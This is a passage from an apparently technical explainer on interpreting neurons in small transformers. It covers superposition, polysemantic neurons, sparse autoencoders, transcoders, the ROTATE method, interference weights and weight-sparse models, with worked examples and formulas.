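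The next table compares the two main studies of addition with the most developed accounts of language neurons from earlier sections.

| Account | Activation | Effect on the logits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Nanda and colleagues | Short formula for 433 of 512 neurons, fitted to their activations | Short formula | Measured on all inputs |
| Addition, Yip and colleagues | Short formula for most neurons, derived from the weights | Short formula | Proven limit for groups of neurons, but a loose one |
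| Base64 neuron in a one-layer SoLU model | Description based on top passages | List computed from the weights | No limit |
| British English neuron in GPT-2 Small | Approximate formula for the context's share of the pre-activation | Unknown, because later layers use the output | Measured on sample texts |
| Automatic token rules for SoLU neurons | Rules built from top passages | Not covered | Measured on sample texts |

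None of the language neurons meets the definition. The output side is best explained for the base64 neuron and the input side for the British English neuron, which is in a different model. Applying both methods to one neuron in gelu-1l would be a clear advance, even without a proof.

The addition neurons come much closer to being understood completely. For a typical neuron in the models with fixed attention, a strength, a frequency and a phase nearly determine both what makes it fire and what it promotes. Trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers would measure the error of this description exactly. The account is still incomplete, because the second frequency needs its own terms and the proven limits apply to groups of neurons.

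### Why arithmetic is easier

The modulo-113 model has 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can check any claim about the model on every input in moments. With gelu-1l's vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, there are 2.3 billion texts of two tokens and more than 110 trillion of three. A researcher can test a language neuron only on a sample of texts, which may not include some rare kinds.

Addition also has a known right answer for every input, so Nanda's team knew what the neurons had to achieve together. There are a limited number of mathematical ways to achieve it. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so it is much harder to say what a neuron in a language model should contribute.

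The architecture also makes the neurons easier to understand. It has no LayerNorm, so there are no normalisation scales to predict. The model outputs its answer only at the equals sign, so the current token is always the same, and each head gives that token less than half a per cent of its attention. One number per head, the share of attention on *a*, therefore describes nearly the whole attention pattern. The model also relies almost entirely on its neurons to produce the answer. When the researchers removed the direct path around the MLP, accuracy didn't change. In a language model, that path and the heads can make many predictions without the neurons.

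Even in arithmetic, a neuron's pattern can be invisible until the numbers are put in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer with 512 neurons that multiplies modulo a prime. With the numbers in their usual order, no neuron had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm, 496 of the 512 did. A number's discrete logarithm is the exponent needed to write it as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 5, for instance, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents 2 and 3. For language, we don't know which arrangement of tokens would make a neuron's behaviour look simple, or whether there is one.

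Some guarantees are possible for language neurons without trying every text. Suppose we simplify the neuron's current-token table T_0 and its head tables T_h, for example by giving all base64 fragments the same score, and call the simplified versions T′_0 and T′_h. If we take the attention weights from the model and leave position and normalisation aside, the error in the pre-activation can never exceed

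max |T_0(t) − T′_0(t)| + Σ_h max |T_h(s) − T′_h(s)|

where each maximum is over the whole vocabulary. This holds for texts of any length because each head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's average error can't exceed its largest error on a single token. The steepest slope of GELU is about 1.13, so the error in the activation is at most 1.13 times as large.

A few odd tokens can make this limit useless. If the worst entry in each of gelu-1l's nine tables is off by 0.3, the limit on the pre-activation error is 2.7, enough to turn a silent neuron into one that fires strongly. Listing the worst tokens as exceptions would tighten the limit but lengthen the account. The account would still take the attention weights from the model, so a complete one would need a short formula for those as well.

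## Why do many neurons resist a single description?

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to web servers and Korean text. It is polysemantic, which means it responds to several unrelated features. A strength, a frequency and a phase are almost enough to describe a neuron used for addition, but a description of the polysemantic neuron would need a separate part for each kind of text, and an analyst couldn't know when the list was complete.

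The usual explanation is superposition. Text has far more features worth detecting than a model has neurons, and most of these features are rare. According to the superposition hypothesis, training therefore stores each feature as a pattern of activity over several neurons, and different patterns share neurons. This overlap causes errors when two features occur together, but rare features seldom do.

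### Three features on two neurons

Suppose a model has only two neurons for recognising Hebrew, Korean and Russian text, and let one token stand for each language. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on Hebrew and Russian text, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 on Korean and Russian text. When active, neuron 1 adds 4 to the Hebrew and Russian logits and subtracts 4 from the Korean logit. Neuron 2 adds 4 to the Korean and Russian logits and subtracts 4 from the Hebrew logit. A constant bias subtracts 4 from the Russian logit.

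| Text | Activations | Logits (Hebrew, Korean, Russian) | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | (1, 0) | (4, −4, 0) | Hebrew, 0.98 |
| Korean | (0, 1) | (−4, 4, 0) | Korean, 0.98 |
| Russian | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 4) | Russian, 0.96 |
| Hebrew and Korean mixed | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 4) | Russian, 0.96 |

An analyst who studied neuron 1 alone would find Hebrew and Russian both among its top passages and at the top of its list of logit effects. These input and output readings would agree, but they wouldn't show how the model tells the two languages apart, which depends on whether neuron 2 is also active.

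The last row shows the drawback of sharing. If each of the three languages occurs independently in 1% of passages, only about 1% of the passages with at least one of them contain more than one. If each occurred in half of all passages, the figure would be 57%, and the scheme would be useless.

Sharing also needs a later non-linear step to clean up the overlap, which softmax can do in a one-layer model. On Hebrew text, the Russian token's logit is 0, which is 4 below the Hebrew token's, so the Russian token's probability is only 0.02.

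Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their model squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When a model with two dimensions was given five features that were often present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two. In larger examples, features first shared a dimension in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When one feature has strength 1, its partner reads as −1, and ReLU sets that value to zero. Without ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions. The researchers generated the data themselves and made the features sparse, so the experiment shows that superposition can happen but is only indirect evidence about neurons in language models.

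### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can have several meanings even when no features overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ · log 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at log 2, or 0.69.

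Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because a coarse distinction that always helps improves prediction more than a fine one that helps a quarter of the time. The model isn't storing extra features in overlapping patterns, since it has no way to tell A from B.

The team also trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. This removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Because of these results, the team stopped looking for an architecture that would give every neuron one meaning.

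### How many neurons look interpretable?

SoLU, an activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress the others, was an earlier attempt at such an architecture. To test it, Elhage and colleagues sampled 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). Members of the team then rated the passages that most activated each neuron, without knowing which type of model it came from.

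In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% passed, and with 60 neurons per model, a gap that small would often arise by chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise.

They rated another 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had SoLU's extra LayerNorm but not SoLU itself. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models, so the extra LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement.

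Even the 35% figure probably overstates how many ordinary neurons have a single meaning, because the evaluators judged only the strongest firings.

### Splitting activations into features

Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and tried to undo the sharing afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations of all the neurons at one position as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. If x is the vector of neuron activations, the autoencoder computes

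f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, e_i is the weights that detect it, d_i is its direction in the space of neurons, and b and c_i are biases. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Without it, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could copy each neuron and learn nothing new.

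The model had 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of width 128. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and analysed most closely one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, leaving about 3,600.

One member of the team then rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on top passages, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal bands and scored bands separately, 412 in all. The score, out of 14, combined the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it matched both the activating tokens and the logit effects. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. This fits the 2022 study, where the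 typical ordinary neuron also failed.

The features also reproduce much of what the MLP does. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides, and 94.5% with the largest autoencoder. They regard such percentages as overestimates because the baseline, a model with its whole MLP set to zero, performs unusually badly.

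### One neuron and two scripts

Neuron 489 in this model responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian and Korean. The autoencoder has a separate feature for Arabic script, and this neuron's activations correlate with that feature better than any other neuron's do, although Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text on which the neuron fires. Its effect on the logits of Arabic tokens is close to zero, slightly positive for most and negative for some.

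The Arabic feature is far more specific. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. At least 27 neurons have coefficients with a magnitude of 0.1 or more in the feature's direction. The three largest by magnitude are negative, so the feature depends partly on certain neurons being less active than usual. The researchers searched every neuron's top 20 passages for Arabic and found one passage, from a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English.

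Hebrew is even harder to find in individual neurons. The autoencoder has a feature that fires on Hebrew text and promotes Hebrew characters. An autoencoder trained on a second model with a different random starting point has a matching feature (correlation 0.92). The best-matching neuron is again neuron 489, with a correlation of 0.1. No neuron had Hebrew letters in its top passages, so someone who read the top passages for all 512 neurons would conclude that the model had no feature for Hebrew.

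Languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. This includes Hebrew and Korean in the two-neuron example.

Features are commonly spread over many neurons. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment by Bricken and colleagues on an open-source one-layer GELU model and reported the result in a comment published with their study. Of the features, 4% were each well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

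### Why the features keep a readable output

A feature's direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and each neuron in a one-layer model adds a fixed list to the logits. The feature's list is therefore the same weighted combination of the neurons' lists:

v_i = Σ_k d_i,k · u_k = W_U W_out d_i

As with single neurons, this is exact only if we hold the final normalisation scale fixed. In a deeper model, later layers would also transform the feature's output before it reached the logits.

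The autoencoder learns only from activations, not from W_out or W_U, so the list is an independent check on a feature's description. For the Arabic feature, the tokens with the largest increases are Arabic characters and the byte tokens that the tokenizer combines to form them. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value. The text the model generated matched the feature's description.

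### Neurons or features?

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Their features can account for what the MLP as a whole does on a text, because each active feature has a recognisable cause and a list of logit effects, and the lists add up. A commenter on the paper pointed out that this may still leave us unable to explain what a particular neuron is doing. In terms of features, the activation of neuron k is

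a_k ≈ b_k + Σ_i f_i d_i,k

which is likely to be a long sum over features that have nothing in common. If all 3,600 or so usable features were spread as widely as the Arabic one, each neuron would have a sizeable coefficient for about 190 of them.

The commenter didn't think this was a defect. The rest of the model receives only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and in this model W_out turns 512 activations into a vector of 128 numbers. At least 384 of the 512 dimensions of activation space therefore have no effect on the prediction. On this view, even the autoencoder has the wrong target, because it has to reconstruct differences between activations that don't affect the MLP's output. Decomposing the MLP's output might work better.

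The argument is convincing if we want to explain predictions, but less so if we want to derive behaviour from weights, because a feature has no input direction in the residual stream. Its activation depends on all 512 neurons, each with its own threshold, so we can't multiply one vector by the embeddings to get a table of token scores. Dunefsky and colleagues describe how this limits what we can learn from experiments. An experiment on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

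Transcoders restore the input side. Each hidden unit of a transcoder reads the MLP's input through one vector and writes to its output through another, just as a neuron does, so we can compute the same token tables and logit effects for it. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so the extra structure doesn't seem to make units harder to interpret. But a transcoder is a trained, imperfect substitute for the MLP, and its weights explain the original neurons only as far as it computes the same thing in the same way.

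### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some features may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had encoder weights pointing in almost the same direction. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired together. Autoencoders trained with other random seeds learned the same direction, so it may reflect something real in the model, but Nanda couldn't interpret it.

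There is also no obvious right number of features. The base64 feature, which split into three in a larger autoencoder, split into many more in one with 16,384 features. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some of this detail is real. With separate features for "the" and for physics, a model could add together their effects on the next token, but a combined feature can more sharply favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics text. They acknowledge that the penalty on activations may also push the autoencoder towards such narrow features.

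A control experiment showed that automatic scores can easily mislead. The team shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. When Claude described the autoencoder's features and predicted their activations, the median score was higher than for the trained model. Many of these features fired on a single token, which makes them easy to describe. But human ratings favoured the trained model, and Claude did no better than chance at guessing which tokens the shuffled model's features promoted. A feature's effects on the output are therefore better evidence than its activations that it is part of the model's computation.

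Supporters concede that the method has serious flaws. One researcher who later reviewed the paper called autoencoders highly imperfect but the most promising current way to learn which concepts a model represents, and expected any method that eventually works to resemble them. The Hebrew feature is a good argument for this position because the autoencoder found it when a search through every neuron had missed it, even if the dictionary's size is arbitrary.

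### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron as the unit and split its weights into parts. Their method, ROTATE, finds these parts without running the model on any text. It relies on kurtosis, which is high when a vector has a large effect on a few tokens and little on the rest. In two language models, the researchers compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of the random ones in one model and 95% in the other.

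ROTATE therefore looks for directions that are close to the neuron's weight vector w but have a higher kurtosis:

1. Draw a random vector h and use it to reflect w, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Multiply v by the unembedding to get a score for every token.
3. Adjust h by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to minimise the loss below. The resulting v is a vocabulary channel.
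4. Mask the tokens whose scores lie furthest from the mean, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
5. Start again from w with a new random h, until there are 50 channels.

The loss is

L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where Kurt is the kurtosis minus 3, so that a bell curve scores zero. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so the first term alone would lead to directions that have nothing to do with the neuron. The cosine term prevents this. With λ = 0.3, one of the values the researchers tried, a channel whose cosine with w is 0.7 costs 0.3. It is worth that cost only if it makes 1 + Kurt at least 2.7 times as large as it was for w.

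Without this masking, 20 runs kept finding nearly the same direction and together accounted for only 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. The researchers also mask tokens that rarely occurred in training, because their extreme vectors would otherwise pull the search toward them.

To test each channel, a language model described it from its top 50 tokens and the passages that activated it most, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the fitting sentences. To test completeness, a judge saw a text on which the neuron fired and five descriptions, one from the neuron's channel that best matched the text and four from other neurons. Picking at random would be right 20% of the time. The baseline used the features from existing sparse autoencoders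 that were most closely aligned with the neuron's weights. The table gives the better of two versions of this baseline.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
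| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed a fairly lenient test, which requires a reliable difference but not a large one. The autoencoders were also trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. ROTATE finds its channels without any text, but the descriptions in these tests came partly from activating passages.

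The channels seem most useful for activations below the strongest. The researchers combined them into two ROTATE descriptions per neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations, and compared these with published descriptions based on the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model chose ROTATE's descriptions over the published ones 63% to 69% of the time.

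By design, ROTATE finds only directions that align with the vocabulary. It would miss the effect of entropy neurons, which write to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Avrahamy and colleagues tested it only on models with many layers. A one-layer model would raise another problem on the output side, because all of a neuron's output channels act at once and in fixed proportions. If one channel raises the logit of "Zx" and another lowers it by the same amount, the neuron has no effect on that logit, however prominent "Zx" is in either channel.

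We also need to check whether an input channel's top tokens push the neuron towards firing. For 20 neurons in Gemma, the researchers ranked all 256,000 tokens by multiplying each neuron's full input weights by the unembedding. Of the channels' top tokens, 97% fell outside the top 200 in this ranking, and the median rank was about 122,000. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this ranking is close to our current-token table. If channels in a one-layer model were similar, most of their top tokens would have little effect on the neuron as the current token, and could matter only through the attention heads. In gelu-1l, the two matrices differ, so we would have to use the embedding instead of the unembedding to split an input direction. We could then look up each channel's top tokens in the neuron's nine tables.

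## Which of the large weights matter?

Some of the largest entries in a neuron's tables make no sense, and the same is true of transcoder units, which have similar tables. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a unit whose highest-scoring input tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These tokens had nothing to do with the text the unit responded to. On the prompt "The team completed all", the largest contribution to the unit came from the embedding of "all".

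An odd table entry may reflect a pattern the analyst has missed, or it may be a side effect of superposition. Each entry is a virtual weight, an effective connection between two units that we find by multiplying the matrices between them. When many tokens and features share few dimensions, the multiplication also produces interference weights, which are connections that training did not select for their own sake.

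### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has width 2, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "bay", (0, 1) for "mind" and (0.8, 0.6) for "Jupiter". A neuron fires after "keep … at" and should raise only "bay". With the output direction (1, 0), it adds 1 to the logit of "bay" and 0 to that of "mind", but it also adds 0.8 to that of "Jupiter". For any output direction,

u_Jupiter = 0.8 · u_bay + 0.6 · u_mind

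If the neuron brought "Jupiter" down to 0 and kept "bay" at 1, it would also have to lower "mind" by 1.33. It has only two output weights, so it can't set three entries independently. In gelu-1l, a neuron's 512 output weights determine a list of more than 48,000 entries.

Training is unlikely to remove an error that barely raises the loss. If "Jupiter" has a probability of one in a million when the neuron fires, its entry adds less than a millionth of a nat (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms) to the loss. Yet the entry is nearly as large as the useful one, so someone reading the list would have to explain it.

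### A toy model of interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such side effects in the toy model of superposition, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It treats this model as a very simple circuit that copies each feature to its own output, with the entries of U = WᵀW as the virtual weights from features to outputs.

Without compression, U could be the identity matrix. With five features of length 1 arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the remaining two. The four weights to other outputs exist because five directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane, and they don't help copy the feature.

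The researchers then put 100 features into 20 dimensions and measured how the loss changed when they removed each virtual weight. They also trained a second copy from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The two "pone" features that Bricken and colleagues compared show a similar pattern, since only the full stop had a large logit effect in both. This is indirect evidence that real models have interference weights too.

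In real models, size doesn't cleanly separate useful weights from interference weights. The effects of Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature on base64 tokens overlap in size with its effects on other tokens. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random matrix with many zeros, while passing 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would no longer isolate the useful ones.

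The note offers two main definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, which the model would have without compression. Under the second, a whole weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If the ideal entry for "bay" were 1.2 and the neuron's entry were 1, the interference would be −0.2 under the first definition, while under the second the whole entry would count as useful.

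Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much compute, so the researchers compared four measures that need less: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect with more credit for effects on strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. They suggest judging each measure by how much of the useful weights' contribution to the loss it preserves, because missing one important weight is worse than missing several minor ones.

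They concluded that toy models can demonstrate interference weights, that several definitions are plausible, and that much more could be learned from toy models. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. A later paper, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), strengthens the case that some of the weights do harm. It describes a method that learns to rank a model's components by importance. When the researchers applied this method to the second toy model and removed the lowest-ranked virtual weights, the loss fell below the intact model's.

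### Expanding a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic, looks for the same effect in a transformer trained on text. The model has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation or biases. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code.

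They replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features, because the neurons were probably polysemantic. Then they multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. The paths give six families of virtual weights, most of which correspond to tables we have used for neurons.

| Family | Corresponding table | Number of weights |
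|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | Direct path, W_U W_E | 21 million |
| Input to features | Current-token table, T_0 | 21 million |
| Features to logits | List of logit effects, u | 17 million |
| Input to logits through the heads | Skip-trigram effects | 84 million |
| Input to features through the heads | Head tables, T_h | 84 million |
| Attention scores between inputs | Query-key tables | 105 million |

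The model has 2.9 million parameters, but its expanded version has 331 million virtual weights. The expanded version gives exactly the same predictions as the original if one adds back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path favours "Mrs", the heads favour "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because only that token gets a fairly high score from all three. The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

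### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers use two measures to sort useful connections from the rest. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let g be the vector of its contributions to the logits on one token of text. Then

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(g)]

where Var_p is the variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities, and E is the average over the text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. A contribution that is the same for every token has no variance, which is right because softmax ignores it.

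A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when we remove only that weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because removing it lowers the average loss.

Both measures have simple formulas for an entry in a neuron's output list. If the neuron adds a · u_c to the logit of token c, and p_c is the token's probability with the neuron active, then

effectiveness = ½ · u_c² · E[a² · p_c(1 − p_c)]

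helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_c(1 − exp(−a · u_c))) + (a · u_c if c comes next, otherwise 0)]

The logarithm in the second formula is the change in the softmax total. When u_c is positive, removing the entry shrinks that total, which makes every other token more likely. If c is the correct next token, the removal also lowers the correct token's logit.

The table applies these formulas to the neuron that promotes "bay", at a position where its activation is 1.

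| Token | Entry | Probability | Effectiveness | Change in loss on removal, if another token comes next | Change in loss on removal, if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bay | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.14 | +0.86 |
| Jupiter | 0.8 | 0.000001 | 0.0000003 | −0.0000006 | +0.80 |

The entries for "bay" and "Jupiter" differ by only a fifth, but the one for "bay" is 250,000 times as effective. It helps if "bay" comes next more than 13.5% of the time. If "Jupiter" never comes next, its entry is very slightly harmful.

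### Size is a poor guide

Helpful and harmful weights occur across the whole range of sizes. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest of its kind, but it is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

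Weights vary far more in effectiveness than in size. For weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Many weights near the top of a list sorted by size therefore hardly ever affect a prediction.

Sorting the entries by size sometimes finds the ones that matter. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest entries were for the Chinese full stop and for bytes that begin Chinese characters, and they were helpful. For another feature, which fires on the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest entries were for Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful entries remained among the helpful ones.

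The input tables can also mislead by showing large weights whose effects cancel. One feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly within repeated declarations in code. Its largest positive input weights are for positions in the text, while its weight for the newline token is small. The position weights are unimportant because position reaches the feature both directly and through the heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and at most about 30% of the feature's threshold.

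The direct weights with the most effect were the newline weight and strongly negative weights for other whitespace tokens. The heads attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");" and provide similar evidence for newlines and other whitespace. The negative weights keep the feature off, or only weakly active, on the other whitespace. An analyst who read only the largest positive weights would have concluded that the feature detects position.

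### How many weights can we remove?

Most of the virtual weights have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8.32, and the trained model reaches 3.38. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more, except among the negative weights from features to logits.

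Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, so no effectiveness cutoff would remove only the harmful ones.

Many helpful weights also remain. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages could be positive by chance, but the statistically clear cases alone amount to tens of millions of helpful weights in the expanded model, many more than the original model has parameters. The researchers estimate that just 2.4% of the weights, still about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%.

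These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, though this doesn't affect the example of "IN" and "utions", because that weight runs directly from a token to a logit. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so a better-trained model might have a different share of harmful weights.

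The researchers suspect that a much shorter description would need different units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens. Another possibility is to split the weight matrices into simpler components. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has tested whether such a split separates real connections from interference in a model where the right answer is known. Olah and colleagues also doubt that the weights are always a sum of separate parts. If a model has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions in one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both.

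### Reading a neuron's tables

For a neuron in gelu-1l, we should therefore sort the output list by effectiveness as well as by size. To calculate the effectiveness of each token c in the list, we can run the model on a large sample of text, average a² · p_c(1 − p_c), and multiply the result by u_c²/2. As before, we hold the final normalisation scale at its value on each text.

We can then test the top entries by ablating them one at a time. To remove an entry, we subtract a · u_c from that token's logit wherever the neuron is active, because editing the neuron's output weights would change many entries at once. Measuring whether this raises the loss takes a lot of text, since the same entry usually helps in some places and hurts in others. The Anthropic study used a billion tokens for each sample of weights.

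On the input side, an entry matters only if it changes the activation. If its contribution to the pre-activation, including any attention weight, is q, removing it changes the activation by

Δa = σ(z) − σ(z − q)

and its effectiveness is ½ · E[(Δa)² · Var_p(u)]. This gives credit to negative entries that keep the neuron off, but not to those for tokens on which it would be off anyway. Contributions that always occur together, such as the two from position in the newline example, should be added before we rank them.

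This can also help with polysemantic neurons. If an odd entry turns out to be effective and helpful, it is probably part of something else the neuron does, so we should extend the description to include it. Interference may be more common in gelu-1l than in the tiny model, because gelu-1l has 94 tokens for every dimension of its residual stream, while the tiny model has 16.

Averages over ordinary text can hide entries that matter only in rare text. An entry for a Hebrew letter might be essential on Hebrew pages but have a very low average effectiveness, so it makes sense to calculate effectiveness separately for different kinds of text. An interference weight that has no effect on ordinary text may also matter on unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An explanation of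 what a neuron is for can leave these weights out, unless it also has to predict the neuron's behaviour on every input.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model to have few nonzero weights instead of sorting the weights afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

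A neuron's tables are much simpler in such a model. If a neuron reads 9 of 2,048 residual dimensions, and each token's embedding has 10 non-zero entries in random places, only about 4% of tokens would have a non-zero score in the neuron's current-token table.

The models also include a full table of scores for each pair of current and next token. Since this table doesn't pass through the residual stream, it can set each pair's score independently, without side effects like the one from "IN" to "utions". The table is practical because the vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens. For gelu-1l, it would have 2.3 billion entries.

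The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. It used one neuron to detect an opening quotation mark and another to tell single from double marks, and an attention head copied the result to the end of the string.

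They also described a circuit that counts nested brackets by averaging over the text so far. From this, they predicted that the full model would fail on long lists, and it did.

The main disadvantage of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still lists this limit and the extra computation as open problems.

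Small circuits can also be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models tested, but the search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit had about 30 units and was over 95% accurate, while choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 units. LayerNorm is part of the problem, because removing most of a model shrinks the residual stream and the final LayerNorm then magnifies whatever is left. Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to sparse training.

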